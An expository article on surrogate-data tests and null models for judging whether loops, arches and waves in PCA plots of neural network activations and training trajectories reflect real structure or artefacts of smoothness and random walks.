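# Surrogate data and null models for geometric claims about neural network activations

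## What a surrogate test is and what a geometric claim asserts

Surrogate data are artificial data that researchers compare with real measurements to test whether a pattern in the measurements needs a special explanation. The method comes from the study of chaos, where an irregular signal can resemble the output of a hidden deterministic system merely because its neighbouring values are similar. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, an early paper on the method, recommends controlling for this with random series that reproduce the similarity but contain no chaos.

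Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, now faces the same difficulty. Papers in the field report circles, helices, rotations and attractors (states to which a system returns after a small disturbance) in a network's activations, the vectors the network computes at each layer for each input position. A geometric claim is a statement that activations have such a shape or motion.

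Geiping and colleagues (2025) made one such claim in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. They wrote that their language model learns to use orbits, or looping paths of its internal state, for arithmetic and complicated deliberation. They had trained the model to run the same block of layers many times before producing each token (a word or piece of a word). They recorded the state after every pass and plotted its path along the six directions of greatest variation, two at a time. On many tokens the state settled at a point, but on others it circled. At the token "3" in a school problem about a three-egg omelette, the path circled in all three plots.

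Loops also appear in these models for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tracked the state from layer to layer inside the repeated block. They proved that if another pass leaves the block's output unchanged, then every layer inside it has settled too. The layers can settle at different points, in which case the state follows the same closed cycle on every pass. The proof doesn't depend on the task being arithmetic, and they illustrated the cycle with a network that has random weights. This cycle occurs within each pass, whereas the orbits of Geiping and colleagues appear from one pass to the next. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. A reader can't distinguish the two kinds of loop from a closed curve on two axes alone.

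### Activations, principal components and autocorrelation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most. Suppose a researcher has T activations of d numbers each, subtracts their mean, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. The covariance matrix C = XᵀX / T records how each pair of the d numbers varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. A direction's explained variance is its share of the total variance. For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the variance is 4.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the horizontal direction explains 90 percent. With thousands of dimensions, the two components shown in a plot may explain far less, and a loop in that plot then describes only that smaller share of the variance.

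The same coordinates come from the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, the T × T table of inner products between all pairs of points. Its eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the points' coordinates in the plot. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is 18 and its scaled eigenvector is (3, −3, 0, 0), which gives the horizontal coordinates of the four points. So the plot depends only on these inner products, and the order of the points matters only if a line is drawn to connect them in sequence.

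A trajectory is an ordered series of activations over tokens, layers, repeated passes or training steps. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes building one over tokens by having the model answer a prompt, running the prompt and answer through the model again, and keeping the final-layer activation at the last prompt token and at each answer token. A 200-token answer therefore gives a trajectory of 201 points.

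Such paths are usually smooth to some degree, and autocorrelation measures how much. For a signal x with mean x̄ and variance σ², the monograph *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines it at lag τ as R(τ) = E[(x(t) − x̄)(x(t + τ) − x̄)] / σ². If each value is 0.9 times the previous value, plus independent noise, then R is 0.9 at lag 1, 0.81 at lag 2 and 0.35 at lag 10. Pure noise has R near zero at every nonzero lag. Some of this smoothness in language models comes from text. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds continuity over a window of about three words and suggests that it reflects how far ahead people plan their sentences.

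Smoothness matters because smooth signals easily form loops. In the monograph, a cosine plotted against its own earlier values forms an ellipse at any small delay and a circle at a delay of a quarter period. If two units carry the same slow wave, one slightly behind the other, plotting one against the other will produce a loop regardless of what the network does with either unit.

### The test step by step

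A surrogate test begins with a test statistic, a single number that measures the claimed structure. For example, astronomers plot the hardness of a flaring galaxy's X-rays against their brightness and take a loop as a sign that one lags the other. Terzić (2026), in *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns*, measures the loop by its normalised signed area. This is the sum of ½(xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ) over consecutive points, with coordinates measured from the points' centre, divided by the area of the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. A path that returns the way it came scores zero, and a clean loop scores close to 1 or −1.

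The analyst has to choose the statistic without looking at the data. In their review *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz (2000) warn that tuning a measure to the data makes a fair comparison with surrogates impossible. This mistake is easy to make with PCA plots. Someone who looks through many pairs of components, finds a loop on the third and fourth, and then measures it there must search the same pairs in every surrogate.

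The analyst next specifies a null model, a simpler account of the data in which the claimed structure is not specifically present. Schreiber and Schmitz describe the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. The analyst then draws B surrogate datasets from the null model and repeats the whole analysis on each. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for attractor networks, reruns all preprocessing on every shuffled dataset when testing for ring and torus shapes. A PCA study needs to refit the components to each surrogate, because otherwise the surrogates are projected onto axes chosen to fit the real data.

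If b surrogates score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The added ones count the real dataset as a member of the group. When the null model is true, the real dataset is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 datasets, so it ranks first with probability 1 / (B + 1). The smallest possible p is therefore 0.01 for B = 99 and 0.001 for B = 999. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the more intuitive b / B rejects true nulls too often. With 20 surrogates, a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null 9.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if the null is true for every gene, and corrections for multiple testing leave those zeros unchanged. Screening thousands of neurons or feature clusters for circles carries the same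 risk.

Schreiber and Schmitz also advise against reporting how many standard deviations separate the data from the surrogates, because many test statistics are far from normally distributed. A high p-value may mean that the null model is adequate or that the statistic does not detect how the data depart from it.

### What common surrogates keep and destroy

| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
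| Shuffle of time points, each vector intact | Every vector, so also the covariances and the unconnected PCA cloud | Order and autocorrelation |
| Phase randomization, separate phases per channel | Each channel's autocorrelation | Relations between channels |
| Phase randomization, shared phases | Autocorrelations and correlations between channels at every lag | Nonlinear structure |
| Amplitude-adjusted phase randomization | The same, approximately, plus each channel's set of values | Nonlinear structure, apart from a fixed rescaling of values |
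| Circular shift, separate offset per channel | Each channel's values and autocorrelation | Timing between channels |
| Circular shift, one offset for all channels | The whole pattern across channels | Alignment with an outside signal |

The table rules out some tests. Shuffling the order of whole vectors cannot test whether activations lie on a ring, because the shuffled vectors form the same ring. It can test only whether the activations move around the ring in order. Circularly shifting all channels by the same offset also leaves the ring unchanged. *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018) uses that shift for a different purpose, to compare recordings from several people.

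Phase randomization starts from the Fourier transform, which expresses a series as a sum of sinusoids, each with an amplitude and a phase. The analyst keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases at random between 0 and 2π, and transforms back. The amplitudes fix the autocorrelation, so the result is as smooth as the original but otherwise random. With several channels, adding the same random phase to every channel at a given frequency preserves the lags between them. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* (Saggar, Sporns and colleagues, 2018) used both versions to test a claim about shape. The study turned brain scans into graphs in which moments of mental arithmetic and memory work lay near the core and moments of rest lay at the edge. Both contrasts were larger than in either kind of surrogate, while moments of watching a video did not differ from the surrogates.

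The Fourier transform treats a series as if it repeated forever, so a difference between its last and first values acts as a sudden jump. Schreiber and Schmitz show a smooth series of 1,500 steps in which this jump accounts for only 0.45 percent of the power but still produces visible fine ripples in the surrogates. A test could then reject the null because of the ripples. They fixed this by shortening the series to 1,350 steps so that its ends matched. Activation paths should get the same check, since the activations at the end of a text may be far from those at the start.

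Phase randomization also pushes the values towards a Gaussian distribution. The amplitude-adjusted version replaces the data with Gaussian numbers in the same rank order, randomizes the phases, and puts the original values back by rank. When a series is short and strongly autocorrelated, this makes the surrogates too rough. An iterative version alternates between restoring the original Fourier amplitudes and the original values until neither step changes anything. For data that also have an axis of experimental conditions, tensor maximum entropy keeps the covariances across time, units and conditions. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) applies this method to a recurrent network.

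A circular shift slides a series along and moves whatever falls off the end to the front. It fails on short signals, even though it looks like the most faithful surrogate. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from 121 people listening to a story. They reconstructed the loudness of the speech from these recordings and correlated the reconstruction with the real loudness in five-second windows. The null distribution should centre on zero, but circular shifts gave one with a mean above zero and a second peak at high correlations. Speech loudness is correlated with itself up to about 2.5 seconds away, and no shift can move the signal further than that in a five-second window that wraps round, so every surrogate was still partly aligned with the original. Geirnaert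 and colleagues calculate that 100 usable shifts require at least 4.25 minutes of signal. By the same arithmetic, 100 usable shifts of an activation path whose autocorrelation lasts ten tokens require about a thousand tokens.

Shuffling erred in the other direction, producing by far the narrowest null distribution, which makes ordinary correlations look significant. Geirnaert and colleagues preferred to pair each reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story, which requires a long recording. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), which computes every possible circular shift at once, notes that the test is valid only if shifting leaves the null distribution unchanged. A path that drifts steadily from start to finish breaks this condition, because wrapping it puts a jump in the middle.

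Terzić's loops show how much the choice of null model can matter. One simulated flare of ten observations, with its outward and return arms close together, had a normalized area of 0.86. Its p-value was 0.022 against shuffles and 0.096 against phase-randomized surrogates. Terzić also pools the surrogates from all null models into one p-value, here 0.043, but reporting only that value would leave out the disagreement. It is also hard to predict which null is stricter. Terzić expected shuffles to make loops look too significant, yet surrogates from a simple autoregressive model (each value a fraction of the last plus noise) gave smaller p-values than shuffles in all four simulated cases and in the one real case.

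### Two ways a null model misleads

If a null model destroys a known property along with the disputed one, rejecting it is weak evidence for the disputed property. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of hormone levels in blood. Phase randomization assumes Gaussian data, which can be negative, but hormone levels cannot. The null is therefore known to be false before the test, yet researchers may attribute the rejection to a more interesting property. Similarly, shuffling activations destroys their autocorrelation, so finding that a path through a text is smoother than its shuffled version only confirms that the activations are autocorrelated, which was already known.

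The unwanted property can be harder to spot. Simulations in *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* show that phase-randomized tests readily reject when a signal's statistics change over time, even without nonlinearity. Shuffle tests can also mislead. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, point out that a shuffle test for zero autocorrelation can have an error rate far from the nominal one, however long the series. This is because the shuffle imposes full independence, and a series can have zero autocorrelation without being independent.

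The opposite failure is a null model that keeps the claimed structure. Take two units with activity cos ωt and sin ωt, which together trace a circle. Phase randomization with shared phases returns the same circle from another starting point, so every surrogate scores the same as the data. Separate phases turn the circle into an ellipse of random width, but in a fifth of draws the ellipse still has at least 95 percent of the circle's area. Terzić's statistic separates the data from these surrogates even less well, because it divides by the area of the enclosing polygon, and even a thin ellipse fills its own polygon. Terzić reports that surrogate areas cluster near plus and minus the observed value when one slow wave dominates. These tests are least informative about a clean, slow, single loop, which is the pattern readers find most convincing on a plot.

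Brain imaging researchers have argued over this failure. An earlier study had compared resting brain scans with Gaussian noise of the same spectrum and covariance, treating the noise as a null model with no changing brain states. Miller, Abrol and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models*, objected that such noise itself contains changing states. They built a signal with a quiet stretch followed by a loud one and generated 60 noise series with the same spectrum. These series also had distinct quiet and loud stretches. Miller and colleagues argued that a valid null for brain dynamics must rarely show such stretches. The objection defeats the conclusion that the brain has no changing states, but not the weaker conclusion that quiet and loud stretches in a scan are no evidence of anything beyond the spectrum.

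### Three separate questions

Much of that dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether the shape is there, whether it goes beyond what simpler properties of the data imply, and whether the network uses it.

Checks of measurement noise and repeatability test whether a shape is present in the data. In X-ray data from the galaxy Markarian 421, Terzić analysed a plainly visible loop of 14 observations. Its area stayed well above zero when he added simulated measurement error, so the loop exists in those data. He used surrogates to test whether the loop is more than two unrelated fluctuating signals would produce, and the p-values ranged from 0.068 to 0.136. This question remains open because the test had little power with so few points and a path that does not close.

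Surrogates cannot settle whether a network uses a shape, because no later layer reads the surrogate data. Settling that requires an intervention that changes the activations along the shape and measures the effect on the output. Either outcome is possible whatever the surrogate test found, since a later layer might read position from a curve that smoothness alone explains, and a circle that passes every surrogate test might have no effect on the output.

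Most of the evidence so far about the orbits in the recurrent language model concerns whether they exist. Geiping and colleagues restarted the model from several different initial states and saw the same orbits return, so the orbits are unlikely to be an accident of one run. But they may have a simpler explanation. Close to a fixed point, each pass acts roughly as multiplication by a matrix, and if the matrix's leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, the state spirals as it settles. Comparing the orbits with surrogate paths from a fitted linear system of this kind would test whether they are anything more than such spirals. Testing whether the model's arithmetic depends on the orbits would require pushing the state off its orbit at the token "3" and checking whether the answer about the omelette changes.

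## Arches and waves that PCA produces from smooth data

When neighbouring points are similar and distant ones are not, PCA can turn a simple progression from one end to the other into an arch, and the later components can look like waves. A PCA plot can therefore show a curve even when nothing in the data circles or repeats. The arch is commonly called the horseshoe, and researchers in several fields encountered it long before anyone plotted a language model's activations. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes recount in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (2008) that archaeologists found it when they tried to put their finds in order, ecologists found it when they compared sites by the species living there, and psychologists named it the Guttman effect.

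### Why the components are sinusoids

Suppose that the similarity of two points, meaning their inner product, depends only on how many steps separate them. Every entry one step off the diagonal of the Gram matrix is then the same number, every entry two steps off is another number, and so on. Mathematicians call a matrix that is constant along its diagonals Toeplitz. In a blog post, *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), hardmath123 explains why the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Multiplying a vector by the matrix replaces each entry with a weighted sum of the entries around it, using the same weights everywhere. A cosine keeps its shape under this operation, because

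½[cos ω(t + k) + cos ω(t − k)] = cos ωk · cos ωt.

For a cosine of frequency ω, the values k steps before and after t average to the value at t times cos ωk, which doesn't depend on t. Multiplying the cosine by the similarity matrix therefore only rescales it, so it is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is g(0) + 2Σ g(k) cos ωk, where g(k) is the similarity at k steps. For a slow wave, cos ωk stays near 1 over the range where similarity is high, so the eigenvalue is large. For a fast wave, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the eigenvalue is small. PCA therefore ranks the waves from slow to fast.

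The calculation is exact on a ring, where every point has neighbours on both sides. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for regular lattices of any dimension. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) obtains sinusoidal components for word representations from a similar symmetry. At the two ends of an open sequence, the weighted sum lacks neighbours on one side, which changes the frequencies slightly and can mix several of them. *The dominance of large-scale phase dynamics in human cortex* also notes this complication, and deliberately uses the sinusoids to measure how finely brain activity varies across space.

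Ten points are enough to see the effect. Let each point have length one, and let the similarity be 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between points two steps apart and 0.9ᵏ between points k steps apart. After PCA's usual subtraction of the mean, the Gram matrix has these leading eigenvectors:

| Point | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.27 | 0.10 |
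| 3 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.26 | −0.44 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Explained variance | 53% | 19% | 9% |

If x is the position counted from the middle of the sequence, running from −4.5 to 4.5, the columns are proportional to sin(0.369x), cos(0.639x) + 0.017 and sin(0.963x). They complete a little over half a wave, about one wave and about one and a half waves. In the PCA plot, the points form an arch that rises from point 1 at (−0.50, −0.30) to points 5 and 6 at (−0.09, 0.31) and (0.09, 0.31), then falls to point 10 at (0.50, −0.30). Plotting the third component against the first gives an S lying on its side. Both shapes are Lissajous curves, which form when two coordinates are sinusoids of different frequency.

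The squared distance between points k steps apart is 2(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which grows with k, so the points keep moving away from where they started, and points 1 and 10 are the farthest apart. Yet these two points have the same second coordinate, so a plot of the second component alone would rise, peak halfway and return to its starting value. The points do rise and fall along this component, but so would any ten points with the same similarities.

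The argument requires only that the squared distances depend on separation, because the centred Gram matrix can be computed from these distances alone. A random walk meets this condition on average, so the paths that networks take during training can produce the same curves.

### Horseshoes in the House of Representatives

Diaconis and colleagues wanted to explain why their three-dimensional map of votes in the US House of Representatives contained two horseshoes, one for each party. The data covered 401 members and 669 roll calls in 2005. They took the distance d between two members to be roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. Because they trusted small distances most, they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d for members who vote alike and flattens out for members who don't. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into coordinates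 by the same centring and eigenvector steps as PCA. PCA on the raw votes produced much the same picture.

Their explanation starts from a model with no curve in it. Members stand at equal spacing on a line from left to right, and each bill cuts the line at a random point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other side voting no. Members i and j out of n then disagree with probability |i/n − j/n|, so their dissimilarity is

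P(i, j) = 1 − exp(−|i/n − j/n|).

Centring removes the constant 1, and what remains comes from the similarity exp(−|i/n − j/n|), which is Toeplitz. Diaconis and colleagues proved that for large n the first two eigenvectors are approximately

- f₁(i) = sin(3.67(i/n − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.07
- f₂(i) = cos(6.39(i/n − ½)), with eigenvalue 0.02

leaving out a small constant in the second. The ten-point example is almost a miniature of this model, because 0.9 is close to e^(−1/10). Over the whole sequence its frequencies come to 3.69 and 6.39.

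The sine peaks about 93 percent of the way along the line, so the members nearest each end turn back slightly on the first axis, which curls the ends of the horseshoe inward. Sorting members by the first component can therefore put the most extreme ones in the wrong order, but sorting them by position along the curve gives the correct order.

For two parties, the model places each party on its own line and sets every dissimilarity between the parties to 1. The first eigenvector has opposite signs in the two parties and follows a shallow cosine within each. The second is the sine above in one party and zero in the other, and the third is the reverse. Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a horseshoe for each party, so the first three axes together show two horseshoes. The model also predicts that the second and third eigenvalues are equal and much smaller than the first. In the voting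 data, the first three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. This matches the model only roughly, because the first eigenvalue is about 17 times the second in the data and about five times in the model.

### One waveform with many delays

Waves can also come from small differences in timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of neurons that all produce the same bell-shaped response z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and its own small delay or advance τᵢ. Neuron i's response is then

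yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

Without the time shifts, one component would describe every neuron. The shifts add a second component shaped like the slope z′, which is positive while the bell rises and negative while it falls. Larger shifts add another shaped like the second derivative, which has three lobes. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though each neuron's activity rose and fell only once, in the same bell shape.

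The shifts need not be large. If the bell is a Gaussian of width s and the shifts have standard deviation σ, independent of the neurons' strengths, the second component has about σ²/2s² times the variance of the first. For example, this ratio is 8 percent when σ is 0.4s. In the study's recordings from a tactile working memory task, the second and third components for the decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons were recorded in different sessions, and their responses could start up to hundreds of milliseconds apart. The study therefore treats these two components as likely artefacts.

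Shifted copies of a vector can produce waves even when the original vector is not bell-shaped. Konstantin (2012) built a vector from 50 random levels, each held for five steps, and made 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount, with values that fell off one end reappearing at the other. When every rotation occurs equally often, the covariance of two positions depends only on the distance between them, so the components are sines and cosines whatever the original vector was. The shifts produce the same Toeplitz structure that smoothness produces in the voting model.

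*How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) includes one version of its analysis in which the recordings were averaged before PCA. Over a three-second window, the first two components were ramps, which a second version of the analysis also found. The third and fourth were sinusoids, which the author attributed to small offsets between signals and did not interpret. Pooling a language model's activations over prompts could also produce sinusoids if the word that triggers a response falls a token or two earlier in some prompts than in others.

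Shinn gave these patterns their current name in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording summarize Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillating components from signals of limited duration that are smooth or shifted in time or space, even when the signals don't oscillate. They note that vision researchers have long known of this effect, because PCA on patches of natural images gives Fourier components when nearby pixels are similar, as they usually are.

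In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) takes this signature from Shinn's work and uses it to defend its own finding about a network trained on nuclear physics. The network's embeddings, the vectors it had learned for each number of protons, split into even and odd numbers on the first two components. The argument is good for this split, because an even–odd alternation is the fastest wave possible in a sequence, and smoothness would put it on the last component. In the ten-point example, that wave explains about 2 percent of the variance. The argument is weaker for the periodicity that the paper also reports in the same plot, because smoothness along the proton numbers would produce slow waves too.

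A phantom oscillation replicates in new data as reliably as a real one, because two recordings with the same autocorrelation have nearly the same Gram matrix and so nearly the same components. Checking the original signals is a better way to tell them apart. If a population oscillates at a given frequency, some of its units, or some fixed combination of them, should go through several cycles in a long enough recording. A phantom wave would instead get slower as the recording gets longer, just as the first component in the voting model covers a little over half a wave however many members there are.

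### Migrations on maps and stages across layers

The best-known misreading comes from genetics. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies across whole continents, mapped each component, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. hardmath123 cites this work as an example of the artefact and points to Novembre and Stephens (2008), who found that the patterns resemble the sinusoids PCA generally produces from spatial data.

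The Toeplitz argument applies to a map much as it does to a line. If genetic similarity falls with distance, the first component tends to be a gradient from one side of the continent to the other, and later components are ridges and troughs. A population that never migrated as a group, and whose members mostly had children with people who lived nearby, would show a gradient that could be mistaken for evidence that a people spread from one corner of the continent. Novembre and Stephens concluded that the patterns do not necessarily reflect specific migrations. The migrations may still have happened, but evidence for them has to come from something other than the presence of waves on the maps.

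Researchers have made the same mistake with neural networks. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher recalls plots of activations across layers that people had interpreted as two behaviours, one that seemed to develop steadily with depth and another that peaked in the middle layers and then fell. These have the same shapes as the first and second columns of the ten-point table. Many networks add each layer's output to what the previous layers produced, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and an arch is the expected result. A second behaviour would need separate evidence, such as a measurement chosen in advance that also peaks in the middle layers.

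### The order along an arch

An arch still keeps the points in their true order. Diaconis and colleagues checked this for the House by ordering the members by their place on the two curves and looking at the original distances. Along this order, distances from the member at one end increased and distances from the member at the other end decreased, as they should if the members lie along a line.

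The order of points along an arch still has to be interpreted. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order of legislators along their curve with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a group that scores members by how often they take the liberal side on 20 selected votes. The two mostly agreed, with some exceptions among Republicans. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht both scored 15 percent but were 125 places apart on the curve, because each had taken the liberal side three times but never on the same vote. Position on the curve reflected similarity in voting, which is close to political ideology but not identical to it. Similarly, an arch in a network's activations supports the claim that the activations put the inputs in a certain order, but a comparison of this kind is needed to tell whether that order represents time, size or something correlated with them.

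The position of the bend may also be informative. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* reports that when a system develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only part of a proof and advised caution. When similarity depends only on separation, the arch is symmetric and bends exactly in the middle. If a bend at the eighth of ten points is more than noise, it means that the path changes faster in some places than in others, and this interpretation does not require a second variable.

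### Choosing a surrogate for an arch

Another commenter on the post suggests permuting the data to break its correlations, repeating the PCA and comparing the eigenvalues. This would detect patterns that come from pure noise, but it would not identify the arch as an artifact. Ten unrelated points of equal length would have nine components of about 11 percent each, whereas the first component of the smooth example explains 53 percent. Smoothness alone would therefore make the test reject its null model.

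Switching to another method doesn't remove the need for a null model either. Dyer and Kording discuss alternatives that drop some of PCA's assumptions, such as independent component analysis, which doesn't require orthogonal components. But they warn that more flexible methods have their own artefacts. For instance, contrastive learning trains a model to place chosen pairs of examples close together, and its results depend on the choice of pairs. They conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many different realities.

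A better surrogate keeps the smoothness of the data. For the ten-point example, it would be a set of autoregressive paths in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. In high dimensions, the first three principal components of these paths have the same wave shapes and explain about 53, 19 and 9 percent of the variance. This kind of smoothness would not explain a real path whose second component explained 35 percent, or one whose first component was the fastest wave.

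Phase randomization is a poor choice here because it joins the end of the sequence to its beginning. With many channels and separate random phases for each, the surrogate's Gram matrix is close to that of points on a ring, where the slowest sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues and together trace a circle. Smooth data with free ends would give an arch, but their surrogates would give closed loops, so a test for closed loops could miss a real one because the surrogates also have them. The autoregressive paths avoid this problem because they leave the ends free.

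## Training trajectories compared with random walks

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so a saved copy of them, called a checkpoint, is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. To see how a network learned, researchers save checkpoints throughout training, run PCA on them and plot the leading components. The plotted path usually curves. According to hardmath123, a 2016 workshop paper using this method found oscillations, and even Lissajous curves, that were hard to explain.

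*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a random walk produces the same curves in a PCA plot, even though each step goes in a new random direction. A curved path in such a plot is therefore no evidence that training went through a turning point.

### The spectrum of a random walk

A random walk follows the rule xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, where the steps ξₜ are independent and have mean zero. Suppose the walk has n points in d dimensions and the average squared length of a step is 1. When d is much larger than n and the steps have their variance spread over many directions, any two steps are almost orthogonal. The squared distance between points i and j is then almost exactly |i − j|, by Pythagoras's theorem.

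These distances determine the centred Gram matrix, G = −½CDC, where D holds the squared distances and C subtracts the mean. The easiest way to find its eigenvectors is through a second matrix L, the path-graph Laplacian, which compares each entry of a vector with its neighbours:

(Lv)ₜ = 2vₜ − vₜ₋₁ − vₜ₊₁,

with v₁ − v₂ and vₙ − vₙ₋₁ at the two ends. Column j of D is V-shaped: it falls in a straight line to zero at position j and then rises again. L gives zero wherever a sequence is straight, so it turns this column into −2 at position j, plus 1 at each end. The end terms are the same in every column, so centring removes them and leaves LG = C. In other words, G undoes L for any vector with mean zero, which makes it the pseudo-inverse of L. The two matrices share their eigenvectors, and each nonzero eigenvalue of G is one divided by the matching eigenvalue of L.

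The eigenvectors are the cosines cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k from 1 to n − 1. Each cosine has a peak or trough half a step beyond either end, so the missing neighbour would have equalled the end point anyway. L multiplies this cosine by 2 − 2cos(πk/n), which equals 4 sin²(πk/2n), so the eigenvalues of G are

λₖ = 1 / (4 sin²(πk/2n)).

The eigenvalues λₖ add up to (n² − 1)/6. For a long walk, λₖ approaches n²/(π²k²), so component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains 60.8 percent, the second 15.2 percent and the third 6.8 percent. The first twelve together explain about 95 percent, regardless of how many dimensions the walk moves in.

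Three points are enough to check the formula. Two orthogonal steps of length 1 form the legs of a right triangle. The formula gives eigenvalues of 1 and 1/3, so the first component explains 75 percent of the variance. This component is parallel to the hypotenuse, whose ends lie √2/2 on either side of its midpoint. The squares of those two coordinates add up to 1, which matches the first eigenvalue.

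Moore and Ahmed (2017) used this pseudo-inverse in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein instead approximated the walk by one that returns to its start. They divided by n(n + 1)/2, the total variance before centring. This alone would give the first component a share of only 20 percent, but they then rescaled the shares to add up to one, which gives the correct law.

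The law doesn't need an enormous number of dimensions. In Moore and Ahmed's simulations, the first component's average share was similar in all dimensions, although it varied more between walks in low dimensions. The smooth arch, however, needs many dimensions. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a five-dimensional walk still looks random on its first two components, while walks in 100 and 500 dimensions look purposeful. The author had once seen similar pictures from a sampler, a program that explores the weights around a trained network, and had decided that it must be drifting in some hidden direction, although every large-scale measurement had indicated that it was unbiased.

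### Low-dimensional plots of high-dimensional walks

Earlier researchers had mapped influenza strains by how well antibodies against one strain worked on another, and two-dimensional maps predicted new measurements about as well as maps with more dimensions. Moore and Ahmed repeated the analysis on artificial measurements generated from a 100-dimensional random walk, and again found that using more than two dimensions didn't improve the predictions. A good two-dimensional fit is therefore weak evidence that a process has only two degrees of freedom.

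Moore and Ahmed offer two better checks, which researchers could also apply to training checkpoints. The first fits the principal components to the first half of the path and measures how much variance they explain in the second half. In a walk that moves equally in all directions, the first component then largely stops dominating. The second plots the average squared distance between points against the number of steps separating them. A high-dimensional walk gives a straight line. The influenza data also gave a roughly straight line, and Moore and Ahmed concluded that a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced them.

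### Momentum, drift and a pull toward the centre

Training differs from a plain walk in several ways. Many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If the carried fraction is γ, the eigenvalues in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's analysis become

λₖ = 1 / [4 sin²(θ/2) · ((1 − γ)² + 4γ sin²(θ/2))], with θ = πk/n.

In a long walk, the second factor is nearly constant for slow waves, so component k's share of the variance returns to 6/(π²k²) as n grows. In shorter walks, momentum smooths the path and moves variance to the first components. With γ = 0.984 and 1,500 steps, the first component's share rises from 61 to about 68 percent.

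Drift is a small constant movement added to every step. Its effects accumulate while the random steps partly cancel, so over n steps, a drift of m times a typical step's length contributes m²n/2 times as much variance as the random steps. Over 1,500 steps, a drift of less than 4 percent of a typical step's length is enough to make the two contributions equal, and the first component then explains about 80 percent of the variance. With stronger drift, the first component aligns with the drift, and the remaining components resemble those of a random walk.

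Near a minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces), the gradient pulls the weights back. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck walk models this with a pull of strength α:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

At each step, the pull multiplies the squared distance from the centre by (1 − α)², and the noise adds about 1. These effects balance when r² = (1 − α)²r² + 1, which gives a radius of r = 1/√(α(2 − α)). Each coordinate crosses zero repeatedly, which is enough to bring a one-dimensional walk back to the centre, but a walk in thousands of dimensions would need all its coordinates near zero at once. The squared coordinates add up to nearly the same total at every step, so the high-dimensional walk stays on a thin shell of radius r. For α = 0.01, the shell lies about 7.1 step lengths from the centre, and a walk that starts at the centre reaches it in roughly 50 steps.

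A random walk with a pull toward a central point behaves like a plain random walk until it nears the shell. In runs of 1,000 steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the PCA plots were almost identical to a plain walk's when the strength of the pull, α, was 0.0001. The plots differed visibly from α = 0.001, and the Lissajous curves were unrecognisable at α = 0.1. A real loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others, and the flattest directions, where the pull is weakest, dominate PCA. Lissajous curves can therefore persist after the trajectory has settled in most directions.

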